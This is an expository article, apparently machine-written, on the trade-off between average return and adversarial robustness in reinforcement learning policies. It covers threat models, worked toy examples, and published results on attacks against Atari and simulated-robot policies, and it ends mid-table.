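# The trade-off between average performance and adversarial robustness in learned decision policies

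## Policies, returns and adversaries

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Programs that play video games and software that steers robots both use policies. Reinforcement learning produces them by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. A policy that gets a high reward under ordinary conditions can fail badly when someone tampers with its observations, sometimes by an amount too small for a person to notice. Policies that withstand tampering often get less reward when there is none. This is the trade-off between average performance and adversarial robustness. The main dispute is how much of the loss in reward comes from the tasks themselves and how much from the way people train policies.

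### Markov decision processes

Most work on the trade-off starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential decisions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s.

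In a simple driving example, a car is on a long bend with a concrete wall on the inside. The state is the car's position, speed and heading, and the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. The reward is 1 for every time step in which the car makes progress, and 0 from the moment it hits the wall. Position alone is not enough for the state, because a car pointing at the wall is more likely to crash than one at the same spot pointing along the road. A state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. This requirement is the Markov property, which gives the Markov decision process its name.

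The return is the total reward over time. When a task has no natural end, the sum could grow without limit, so researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy π is then

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a car that never crashes has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a car that hits the wall after five steps has a return of about 4.1. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and 4.9, so a crash lowers the return by a larger fraction when γ is closer to 1. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. It is high when the car is in the middle of the lane and low when the car is half a metre from the wall and pointing towards it.

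All this assumes that the agent sees the true state. A real car has only sensor readings of its position, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a car that plans its route from slightly wrong GPS coordinates and drives into a wall. If the errors are random with known probabilities, an extension of the model, the partially observable MDP, already covers them, and a good policy can combine many past readings into a better estimate. But that extension fixes the probability of every reading in advance, so it doesn't cover an adversary who chooses each reading to cause damage.

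### Four threat models

An adversary chooses disturbances to lower the policy's return. It may be a real attacker or a hypothetical one used for analysis, as when an engineer asks what is the most harm a faulty sensor could do. A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, by how much, and what it knows. Four threat models cover most of the literature.

| Threat model | What changes | What stays as it was | The car |
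|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The readings, by chance | The true state and the dynamics | GPS readings scatter around the true position |
| Manipulated observations | The readings, by an adversary's choice | The true state and the dynamics | Someone shifts the reported position by up to half a metre |
| Changed dynamics | How the world responds to actions | The accuracy of the readings | The road has less grip than in training |
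| An opponent in the same world | The true state, through the opponent's actions | The accuracy of the readings and the rules of the world | Another driver crowds the lane |

Random noise is the mildest of these and strictly speaking has no adversary. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, distinguishes it from adversarial disturbance. The noise comes from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, regardless of what the agent is doing. For the car, errors to the left and to the right mostly cancel over successive readings.

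An adversary who manipulates observations can make every error point the same way. Zhang and colleagues write the manipulation as a function ν: in true state s the policy receives ν(s) and acts on it, while the environment moves on from s itself. The adversary may only choose readings from a perturbation set B(s). In their experiments this is

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε}

that is, all readings in which no single coordinate differs from the truth by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Some limit is necessary. If the adversary could report any state at all, the observation would carry no information and the problem would become trivial.

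Suppose ε is half a metre and the policy aims to pass the wall at 30 centimetres, which gives a shorter route. The adversary reports that the car is half a metre further from the wall than it is. The policy steers inwards, and the car hits the wall before the reading falls to 30 centimetres. Under the same false reading, a policy that aims for a full metre ends up half a metre from the wall.

Research on this subject also began with this threat model. Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to a picture could make an image classifier name the wrong object; such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A few years later, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained networks on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three different algorithms, then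 altered the screen images using a one-step attack that needs little computation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. When the attack was instead allowed to change a few pixels by a large amount, the best attack on one Pong policy was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

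A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the altered screen in that format would round the change away, so the attacker needs access to the numbers that enter the network. Huang and colleagues suggested a physical counterpart, paint on a road that confuses a lane-following car, but did not test it. Attacks have since become considerably stronger. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, soon set out to compare adversarial changes with random noise and to time attacks for the moments when they would do the most damage. *ARB4WM* (2026) extends the testing to world models, which are agents' learned predictors of how their surroundings will develop.

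When the dynamics change, the agent still sees the true state, but the environment behaves differently than it did in training. The usual formalism is the robust MDP, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains from the basics. The designer specifies an uncertainty set of plausible transition probabilities, for instance all those close to the frequencies in a limited record of past trips. Once the policy is fixed, an adversary, conventionally called "Nature", picks the transition probabilities from this set that give the policy the lowest return.

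In the basic version, Nature chooses only once, so a policy with memory can learn that choice and exploit it. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and Nature decides which. For γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of about 2.4. A policy that picks an action at random once, observes the resulting state, and from then on takes the action that leads to the good state guarantees about 4.3. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shape of the uncertainty set largely determines how cautious the resulting policy is. For example, a driving policy will go more slowly if the set allows every metre of the road to be icy at once than if it allows only one icy patch.

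Giving an attacker direct control over a sensor is a strong assumption. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera records only by moving in front of it. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The paper therefore models the adversary as a second player in a shared game, where both players' actions change the true state and the observations stay accurate. The rules of the game limit the opponent's moves, but no ε bounds the resulting change in the victim's observations, which may be large.

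The four leave out some adversaries, such as those that corrupt the reward signal during training or the actions on their way to the motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses corrupted actions, which have been studied less. Robustness to one threat model also does not automatically carry over to another. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the fragility of current robust policies to their designers' habit of preparing for a single type of disturbance.

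The adversary's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker has the policy's network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker does not. Huang and colleagues had their black-box attacker train its own policy on the same game, find changes that damaged that policy, and apply them to the target. Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but they still did significant harm in most of the games. Gleave and colleagues let their adversary play against the victim any number of times without access to its network. They hold the victim fixed, as a company would with a system it had tested and released.

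### Clean, attacked and worst-case return

Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π when adversary ν supplies its observations. Three quantities follow.

- The clean return is the expected return when nothing interferes. Many papers call it natural or nominal return.
- The attacked return is J(π, ν) for one specified attack ν.
- The worst-case return is the minimum of J(π, ν) over every adversary that the threat model permits.

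The worst-case return can only fall or stay level as ε grows, and it never exceeds the clean return because the adversary can choose to do nothing. The return under a particular attack, however, can exceed the clean return. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on a simulated humanoid did not lower its average score, which was 5,495 under attack and 5,271 without. Scores varied a good deal from run to run, so the increase is probably due to chance.

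Experiments report returns under attack, which are only upper limits on the worst-case return because a better attack might lower them further. Readers, however, tend to take them for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). It scored 3,168 undisturbed, 2,915 under random noise, 1,799 under an attack from earlier work, and 734 under their strongest attack. Using only the earlier attack would have overstated the policy's worst-case return by more than a thousand points, and even 734 may be too high.

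A policy whose return drops little under attack can still have a low worst-case return. A parked car, for example, earns nothing with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar result on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, when they tried to make a policy robust by attacking it during half of its training steps. The resulting policy scored −11 with no attack and −11.55 under the strongest attack. Ordinary PPO lost 80 per cent of its return on the same task, falling from 4,620 to 914, but still scored far higher in both conditions.

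### The trade-off frontier

Here are three invented policies for the car on the bend, with invented returns.

| Policy | Clean return | Worst-case return | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close line: hugs the wall | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Wide line: keeps a metre away | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Nervous line: keeps a metre away and brakes at every flicker of the sensor | 50 | 45 | 10% |

On a plot with clean return on the horizontal axis and worst-case return on the vertical axis, the close line is far to the right and near the bottom. The wide line is further left and much higher. The nervous line is below and to the left of the wide line, so the wide line dominates it, meaning that it is better on both measures. The nervous line would still rank best by the share of clean return lost.

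The trade-off frontier is the set of policies for which neither clean return nor worst-case return can be raised without lowering the other. If these three were the only policies possible, the frontier would consist of the close line and the wide line. Switching from the wide line to the close line gains 20 points of clean return but loses 50 points of worst-case return. Switching from the nervous line to the wide line raises both returns, so there is no trade-off between those two policies. A robust policy that earns less than an ordinary one on a clear day may therefore be below the frontier, in which case better training could recover some of the difference without lowering its worst-case return.

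Lotteries between policies give intermediate returns. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the close line and the wide line has a clean return of 90 and a worst-case return of at least 35. A fourth policy with returns of 85 and 30 would do worse than the coin toss on both measures, though neither line alone dominates it. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes such lotteries in its definition and sets a stricter test, under which a policy is dominated only if some lottery over the others does at least as well against every attacker, including weak ones. The nervous line might not be dominated by this standard if it did better than both of the others against some attack of middling strength.

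A policy can have the highest possible worst-case return and still not be on the frontier. Grand-Clément shows this with two candidate worlds, where no policy can earn more than 1 in the first world. One policy earns 1 in the first world and 2 in the second, while another earns 1 in both. Both policies have the same worst-case return, so a designer who maximises only the worst case has no reason to prefer the first policy, even though it earns more in the second world and no less in the first.

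Nobody knows the true frontier for a task like Hopper, but if one measured policy beats another both with and without attacks, the other must lie below the frontier. Liu and colleagues write that training against the worst case often lowers return when attacks are weak or absent. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with a modified PPO that penalises large changes of action when the observation changes slightly. One version scored 3,523 without attacks and 1,403 under the strongest of their attacks, against 3,168 and 734 for ordinary PPO, so on these measurements the ordinary policy was not on the frontier. A second version, which computed the penalty differently, scored 3,704 and 1,224. Compared with the first, it seems to trade about 180 points under attack for about 180 points without attacks. This may be an accident of two training runs, because on Walker2d the first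 version beat the second on both scores, with 4,912 and 2,468 against 4,487 and 2,076.

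## Why fine-grained signals raise average return and make policies fragile

Training for clean return pushes a policy to use every cue that helps predict the best action, even faint ones. Many faint cues are fine-grained signals, meaning a change within the perturbation budget can erase or reverse them. A policy that combines many of these signals can choose correctly on almost all ordinary observations but fail on almost all manipulated ones. Two examples small enough to work by hand show how this happens.

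### Many weak cues against one strong cue

An agent guesses a hidden number y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A right guess wins a point and a wrong guess loses one. Before each guess, the agent sees 901 cues. One strong cue equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y the rest. The other 900 are weak, and each is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak cue matches the sign of y about 54 per cent of the time.

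The average of the weak cues still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 1/30. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the average earns 0.997 points per bet, compared with 0.90 for an agent that follows the strong cue. Combining the average and the strong cue with optimal weights raises accuracy to 99.95 per cent.

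An adversary that can change every cue by up to 0.2 shifts each weak cue by 0.2 against y, so the mean of each becomes −0.1y. The average of the weak cues then has the right sign 0.13 per cent of the time, and the agent that follows it loses 0.997 points per bet. The strong cue also moves by 0.2 but keeps its sign, so the agent that follows it still earns 0.90.

A shift of 0.2 is small compared with the ordinary scatter of a weak cue, and random changes of that size have almost no effect. The table gives the share of correct bets.

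| What happens to the cues | Average of the weak cues | Strong cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.87% | 95% |
| A coin toss moves each cue up or down by 0.2 | 99.84% | 95% |
| Noise with standard deviation 3 hits the weak cues only | 83% | 95% |
| Noise with standard deviation 3 hits every cue | 83% | 62% |
| An adversary moves each cue by 0.2 against y | 0.13% | 95% |

The signal in the 900 weak cues adds up to 90. If each cue changes by 0.2 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.2 × √900 = 6. The adversary changes every cue in the same direction, for a total of 180, twice the signal. With d cues, coordination makes the same small changes √d times as powerful, so the gap between the effects of noise and manipulation widens as observations become more detailed. Return under random noise is therefore a poor guide to worst-case return, as the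 scores of the ordinary Hopper policy showed.

Heavy noise hurts the averaging agent, but averaging is still better than following the strong cue if the same noise affects every cue. If the strong cue stays clean, following it is better.

The trade-off also depends on the adversary's budget, ε. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can only halve the weak signal, and the average is still right 93 per cent of the time. For budgets below about 0.045, the averaging agent beats the strong-cue agent both with and without the adversary, so there is no trade-off between average performance and robustness.

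The example is an instance of a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the general version the strong cue equals y with probability p, and d weak cues have mean ηy and variance 1. Standard accuracy is the share of correct answers on undisturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is the share that stays correct when an adversary picks the worst permitted change. The theorem states that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

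p/(1 − p) × δ

against an adversary that can change every cue by ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on clean inputs can be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack, and one with 96 per cent can keep at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent the bound is also 95 per cent, which the strong cue alone achieves.

The bound holds because the attack produces observations that also occur naturally. Suppose y is +1, the strong cue correctly reads +1, and the adversary has reversed the weak cues. The agent would see the same thing on an undisturbed bet where y is −1 and the strong cue is wrong. The strong cue is wrong on 5 per cent of undisturbed bets. An agent that is right on 99 per cent of undisturbed bets can fail on at most a fifth of these, so when the cues conflict in this way it must follow the weak cues at least 80 per cent of the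 time. Under attack, the cues conflict in this way on 95 per cent of bets and following the weak cues is always wrong, so the agent is correct on at most 0.2 × 95 = 19 per cent of bets.

This argument does not depend on how the agent learned. Tsipras and colleagues stress that the trade-off comes from the data distribution and persists even with infinite data. They also prove a related result for a common type of linear classifier when the weak cues are slightly stronger. Ordinary training gives this classifier more than 99 per cent standard accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p on both measures.

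How closely the model resembles real data is disputed. Its contrast between a few strong cues and many weak ones matches the usual description. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, builds its artificial data with strong robust features and weak but more numerous non-robust ones. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifts in the model do not produce proper adversarial examples. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but the shifted weak cues are typical of the other value of y, and even a perfectly informed observer would usually bet on that value. The objection has less force for decision policies, because the bet pays out on the true y whatever the cues show, just as a wall stays where it is when someone shifts a car's reported position.

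Another objection is that real classes may be far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that nearly identical images from different classes are so rare that standard test sets contain none, and concludes that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. This shows that a good classifier exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on brittle cues even when a perfect alternative exists. The separation argument also may not apply well to control, where states vary continuously and two readings closer together than ε can require different actions.

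### How far to trust a sensor

The second example has a single sensor. A car estimates its sideways distance x from the centre of the lane. The distance varies with variance q = 1, and the sensor reads x plus noise with variance r = 0.1. To keep the algebra short, suppose that x is a fresh draw at every step, so earlier readings do not help. The car multiplies each reading by a gain k and uses the result as its estimate. The mean squared error is

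(1 − k)²q + k²r

The first term is the error from giving the sensor too little weight, and the second is the error from sensor noise that enters the estimate. If r rises by a small amount, the total error rises by k² times that amount, so k² measures the sensitivity to sensor noise.

| Gain k | Error when r = 0.1 | Error when r = 1 | Sensitivity k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
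| 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |

The best gain for r = 0.1 is q/(q + r) = 0.909. If fog raises r to 1, the error of this estimator rises from 0.091 to 0.83. An estimator with k = 0.5 has three times the error in clear weather, but its error in fog is only 0.50. The two estimators have equal error at r ≈ 0.42, about four times the noise that the designer expected. Between k = 0 and k = 0.909, every increase in the gain lowers the clear-weather error and raises the sensitivity. Above 0.909, increasing the gain raises both, so k = 1 is never a good choice here.

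Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that the same thing happens in linear systems with many state variables and many sensors. They studied linear filters, which update their estimate of the state with each new reading. They showed that the smallest sensitivity a filter with error of at most δ can have strictly decreases as δ rises, from the Kalman filter, which has the lowest error, to a filter that ignores the sensors. Among the filters with the smallest sensitivity for their level of error, the most accurate is therefore the most sensitive.

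The proof assumes that the system's behaviour and the filter's gain do not change over time, that all noise is Gaussian and independent, and that the system is stable (its state settles down when nothing disturbs it). The result extends to most unstable systems, though the paper leaves one borderline case open.

A more important limit is that "sensitivity" does not capture the damage from a single worst-case input, as Al Makdah and colleagues say. It measures how the average error responds when the statistics of the noise change. In the betting game, these two quantities differ greatly. Control with worst-case disturbances needs a separate analysis.

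For changes in noise statistics, however, there is an exact remedy. If the total extra noise variance can be at most c, a designer should minimise the error plus c times the sensitivity. In the one-sensor example, this means using the gain that would be optimal for an ordinary estimator if the sensor's noise variance were r + c. For c = 0.9, that gain is 0.5.

The same trade-off appeared in simulations of a vehicle that follows a set path using positions from a camera. With the expected noise, a controller built on the Kalman filter followed the path more closely than one built on a robust filter. When the noise variance was 25 times higher, the order reversed. A further test used realistic camera errors for clear and rainy weather from the driving simulator CARLA. Although these errors were not Gaussian, the filter that was most accurate in clear weather, out of six, still degraded most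 in rain. The vehicle is a borderline case that the theorem leaves open, so these results are numerical evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

### Sensitive directions in trained game policies

Deep policies take in thousands of numbers at once, and these inputs aren't labeled as weak or strong cues, so the evidence that policies use fine-grained signals is indirect. Much of it comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022). The paper defines a high-sensitivity direction as a pattern of pixel changes that greatly lowers a policy's return, while random changes of the same overall size do not.

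To find such patterns, Korkmaz took one random screen from an Atari game and computed a very small change that made the policy switch to another action. She then added the same change to every screen of a different episode, sometimes in a different game. The table gives the loss of score, where 0 is the undisturbed score and 1 is the score of an agent that always takes the worst action.

| Game | Random noise of equal size | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
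|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The contrast with random noise is what we would expect from the betting game. A single pattern works in many states, and even across games, which suggests that the policies have learned similar cues, because flaws peculiar to one network would not carry over. But the result depends on how the pattern is computed. With a second standard method, a pattern from the same game reduced performance by only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond.

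Korkmaz also found that 71 per cent of the changed actions in CrazyClimber switched to one particular action, and 35 per cent did so in JamesBond. She argues that this consistency means the pattern corresponds to a cue that the policy uses when choosing that action. This is reasonable evidence that policies respond to the cue, but the explanation also requires the cue to raise clean return, which these results do not establish.

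Policies trained to resist attacks share some weaknesses with ordinary policies. When Korkmaz applied patterns computed from ordinary policies to policies trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, the loss was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. However, she chose a pattern size at which random noise was harmless, rather than the perturbation budget the policies were trained to withstand, so these losses do not prove that the policies fail within that budget.

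The earlier paper *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) examined the scale of the image details that determine a policy's action. Any pattern of pixel changes is a sum of waves, ranging from high spatial frequencies, which alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel, to low ones, which change brightness gradually over broad areas. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the smallest changes that switched an adversarially trained policy's action were at lower frequencies than those that switched an ordinary policy's action. Adversarial training seems to have made the policies less dependent on the finest detail but more exposed to coarser changes.

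The same paper measures how much value a policy loses, by its own estimate, when a single pixel is blacked out. The ordinary RoadRunner policy was sensitive to a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit. In BankHeist, the sensitive area was the fuel gauge, which is small but important because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. A policy that ignored the gauge would be harder to fool but would play worse. Adversarially trained policies were sensitive to different areas than ordinary policies in RoadRunner and Freeway, but to a similar area in BankHeist. Blacking out a pixel can change it a lot, so these results show which pixels affect the policy's value estimate more than they show how small an attack could be.

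### How errors compound over a sequence of decisions

A wrong bet scores two points less than a right one and doesn't affect later bets. In most decision problems, though, a wrong action also changes the next state. As *ARB4WM* points out, a disturbed observation alters actions, later states and the accumulated return, and attacks on a few well-chosen frames can degrade behaviour long afterwards.

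A rough calculation shows how much recovering from mistakes can matter. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action in 1 per cent of steps, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If the policy recovers immediately, it spends an average of one step per episode in error. If its first mistake takes it into states it never learned to handle, and it stays there, the average is 37 steps. For episodes of 200 steps, the averages are 2 and 114. Real tasks lie somewhere in between. A car that drifts slightly in a wide lane can correct itself at the next sensor reading, but a car half a metre from a wall may hit it before then.

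Korkmaz's experiments contain examples of both. In CrazyClimber, the constant push towards one action left the agent stuck in a state from which almost any other action would probably have freed it. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the disturbance also changed what the policy would have done given clean screens, which indicates that the agent had moved out of its usual situations.

In JamesBond, computing a new pattern for every screen caused a loss of only 0.10, even though each pattern was aimed at the current state, while one fixed pattern caused a loss of 0.61. The new patterns pushed the agent towards a different action each time, whereas the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. Consistent errors added up over time while scattered ones partly cancelled, much as they did across the 900 cues. In TimePilot, however,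 the new patterns did more damage than the fixed one.

Fine-grained signals may also be least reliable in the unfamiliar states that a policy reaches after a mistake. No experiment on policies in this literature isolates that effect, but *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from medical images. It compares ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults. On one set of tissue images, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 25 per cent when the images were faulty, while the adversarially trained classifier scored 46 per cent on the faulty images. On faulty retinal scans, the ordinary classifier scored 28 per cent and the adversarially trained one 61 per cent. The adversarially trained classifier had no such advantage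 on chest X-rays. The classifiers had not been trained on these faults, and such training might have narrowed the gap.

### Useful cues or artefacts of limited data

All this assumes that the faint cues are real, but they could be accidents of the training data. Among thousands of pixels, some will match the right answer by chance in any finite sample, and a network that picks them up gains nothing on new data. If all the fragile cues were accidental, more data would remove them without lowering clean return.

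Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, designed an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, meaning it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays at or above zero when an adversary picks the worst change for each input. In the betting game with ε = 0.2, an attack lowers the strong cue's average from 0.9 to 0.7 and a weak cue's from 0.1 to −0.1, so the weak cue is useful but not robustly useful.

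The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and had four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a random target class for each training image, and change the image very slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that neither network has seen.

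If the small changes exploited only quirks of the training sample, the new classifier should have done no better than chance (10 per cent). It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 43.7 per cent of the time. The fine-grained signals must therefore also predict the true class in new photographs.

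Later work has reproduced this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent in the same two experiments. Mouton and colleagues ran the random version on five sets of medical images and scored well above chance on all of them, for example 59 per cent on the tissue images, where guessing would give 11 per cent. They also found that discouraging the use of these signals during training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points.

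Useful cues explain only some of the fragility, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Crawford and colleagues looked for "adversarial bugs", their term for attacks that exploit no predictive feature. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. Copies trained on the same data tend to learn the same useful cues, so an attack that fools one network but barely affects the other four probably exploits a flaw specific to that network. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, about 64 per cent of successful attacks had little effect on the copies. When the limit was 8/255, almost all successful attacks noticeably affected the copies too.

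Repairing a blind spot removes no useful information. The same study tested a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights make little difference. The method cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64 to 28 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 67 to 79 per cent. Earlier work with it had found no loss of clean accuracy. The useful cues remained as easy to reverse as before, and accuracy at 8/255 stayed below 1 per cent. Some robustness to very small input changes may therefore be possible without losing clean accuracy, while robustness to larger ones requires giving up useful cues. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for the simple models it analyses, where the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would disappear without them.

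It is unclear which of these weaknesses matters more in policies. Huang and colleagues changed Atari screens by well under 1/255 per pixel, in the range where bugs were common among image classifiers. But their attacks often transferred to other policies, as did Korkmaz's patterns, and bugs as Crawford and colleagues define them should not transfer like this.

### Whether more data or larger models remove the trade-off

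In theory, more data may or may not help. It never helps in the betting game, but it does in a linear model that Ranade and Sahai (2026) study in *The Fourth Quadrant*. In their model, the answer depends on one direction in the input, and d other directions are irrelevant. This structure arises when many noisy sensors measure the same quantity. A rule learned from a few examples picks up the right signal, but also puts some weight on irrelevant directions that happened to appear in those examples. New inputs are unrelated to this leftover weight, so its effect mostly averages out, but an adversary can align its changes with the weight and get the full effect.

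More examples shrink the residue, but robustness requires more of them than accuracy does. If the signal's variance is s times that of each irrelevant direction, low error on new inputs requires on the order of d/s² examples, and low sensitivity to an adversary requires on the order of d²/s². In this model, a fragile rule is a sign of too little data, even when its accuracy is excellent.

Results on real images are more like the betting game. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on data sets of increasing size. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the data grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. If the loss were purely a statistical artefact of limited data, it would have shrunk with more data.

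*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they lost on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the data set and threat model. The loss was largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The gap to the best ordinary classifiers has narrowed over the years but has not closed. Because the comparisons use published models whose training also differed in other ways, the figures measure the loss under current methods, not the smallest loss possible.

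To test how far scale alone could improve robustness, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted curves to the results. Their best model correctly classified 74 per cent of attacked images, when the best accuracy on clean images was close to 100 per cent. The curves level off near 90 per cent, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. People also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth no longer fitted their original label. Part of the remaining gap between attacked and clean accuracy therefore comes from a threat model that lets the adversary change the right answer, much as it can in the betting game.

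Scale helps more clearly against milder disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models on random changes, masks, corruptions and style shifts. Ten times more training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4 per cent. The tests did not include worst-case changes computed from the model itself.

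There is less direct evidence on larger decision policies. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as agents that use software tools. Within every family, larger models did better on undisturbed tasks, but their losses when the reward or the environment's responses changed mostly did not shrink with size, and some grew. Losses from altered observations stayed below 5 per cent at all sizes, far less than Atari policies lose to a well-chosen change of pixels. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that more computation at the time of use can raise performance on clean inputs without raising it under attack, although it can help considerably when training has prepared the model to use it.

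## How robustness is measured

For most tasks, researchers cannot try every adversary that the threat model permits, so they can only bound a policy's worst-case return from above and below. If an attack lowers the return to 60, the worst case is at most 60. A certificate is a proven lower bound, so a certificate of 35 means that no permitted adversary can force the return below 35.

certificate ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under the strongest attack found

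The policy's worst-case return could be anywhere between its certificate of 35 and its attacked return of 60. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a better proof would raise the lower one, without any change to the policy. Suppose another policy has a certificate of 20 and an attacked return of 50. The first policy looks better on both figures, but its worst case could be 36 while the other's is 49. The first would be certain to rank higher only if an attack had brought the second's return below 35.

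Most experiments on deep policies use attacks alone. The region of ignorance then extends down to the lowest return that the task allows.

### Six attacks on simulated robots

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* how to compute the worst case exactly in a small enough environment. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. At each step, the adversary picks a false reading, the policy responds, the environment moves to its next state, and the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward. The adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and its optimal solution is the strongest possible adversary against that policy.

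In one example, an agent crosses a grid with traps while an adversary may replace its observed position with any neighbouring cell. The agent reaches its goal when there is no adversary, but repeatedly walks into a trap under the optimal one. Because the agent used a lookup table, the failure comes from the policy itself rather than from a neural network's errors on unusual inputs.

Simulated robots have continuous states, described by 11 numbers for Hopper and 111 for Ant, a four-legged robot. Computing the optimal adversary exactly is infeasible for these robots, so researchers train a second neural network as the adversary and hope it comes close to the optimum. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used this learned adversary, called SA-RL, along with five other tests. In each test, every number in the observation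 may change by at most ε.

| Test | What the attacker looks for | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing; each change is a random draw | Only the budget |
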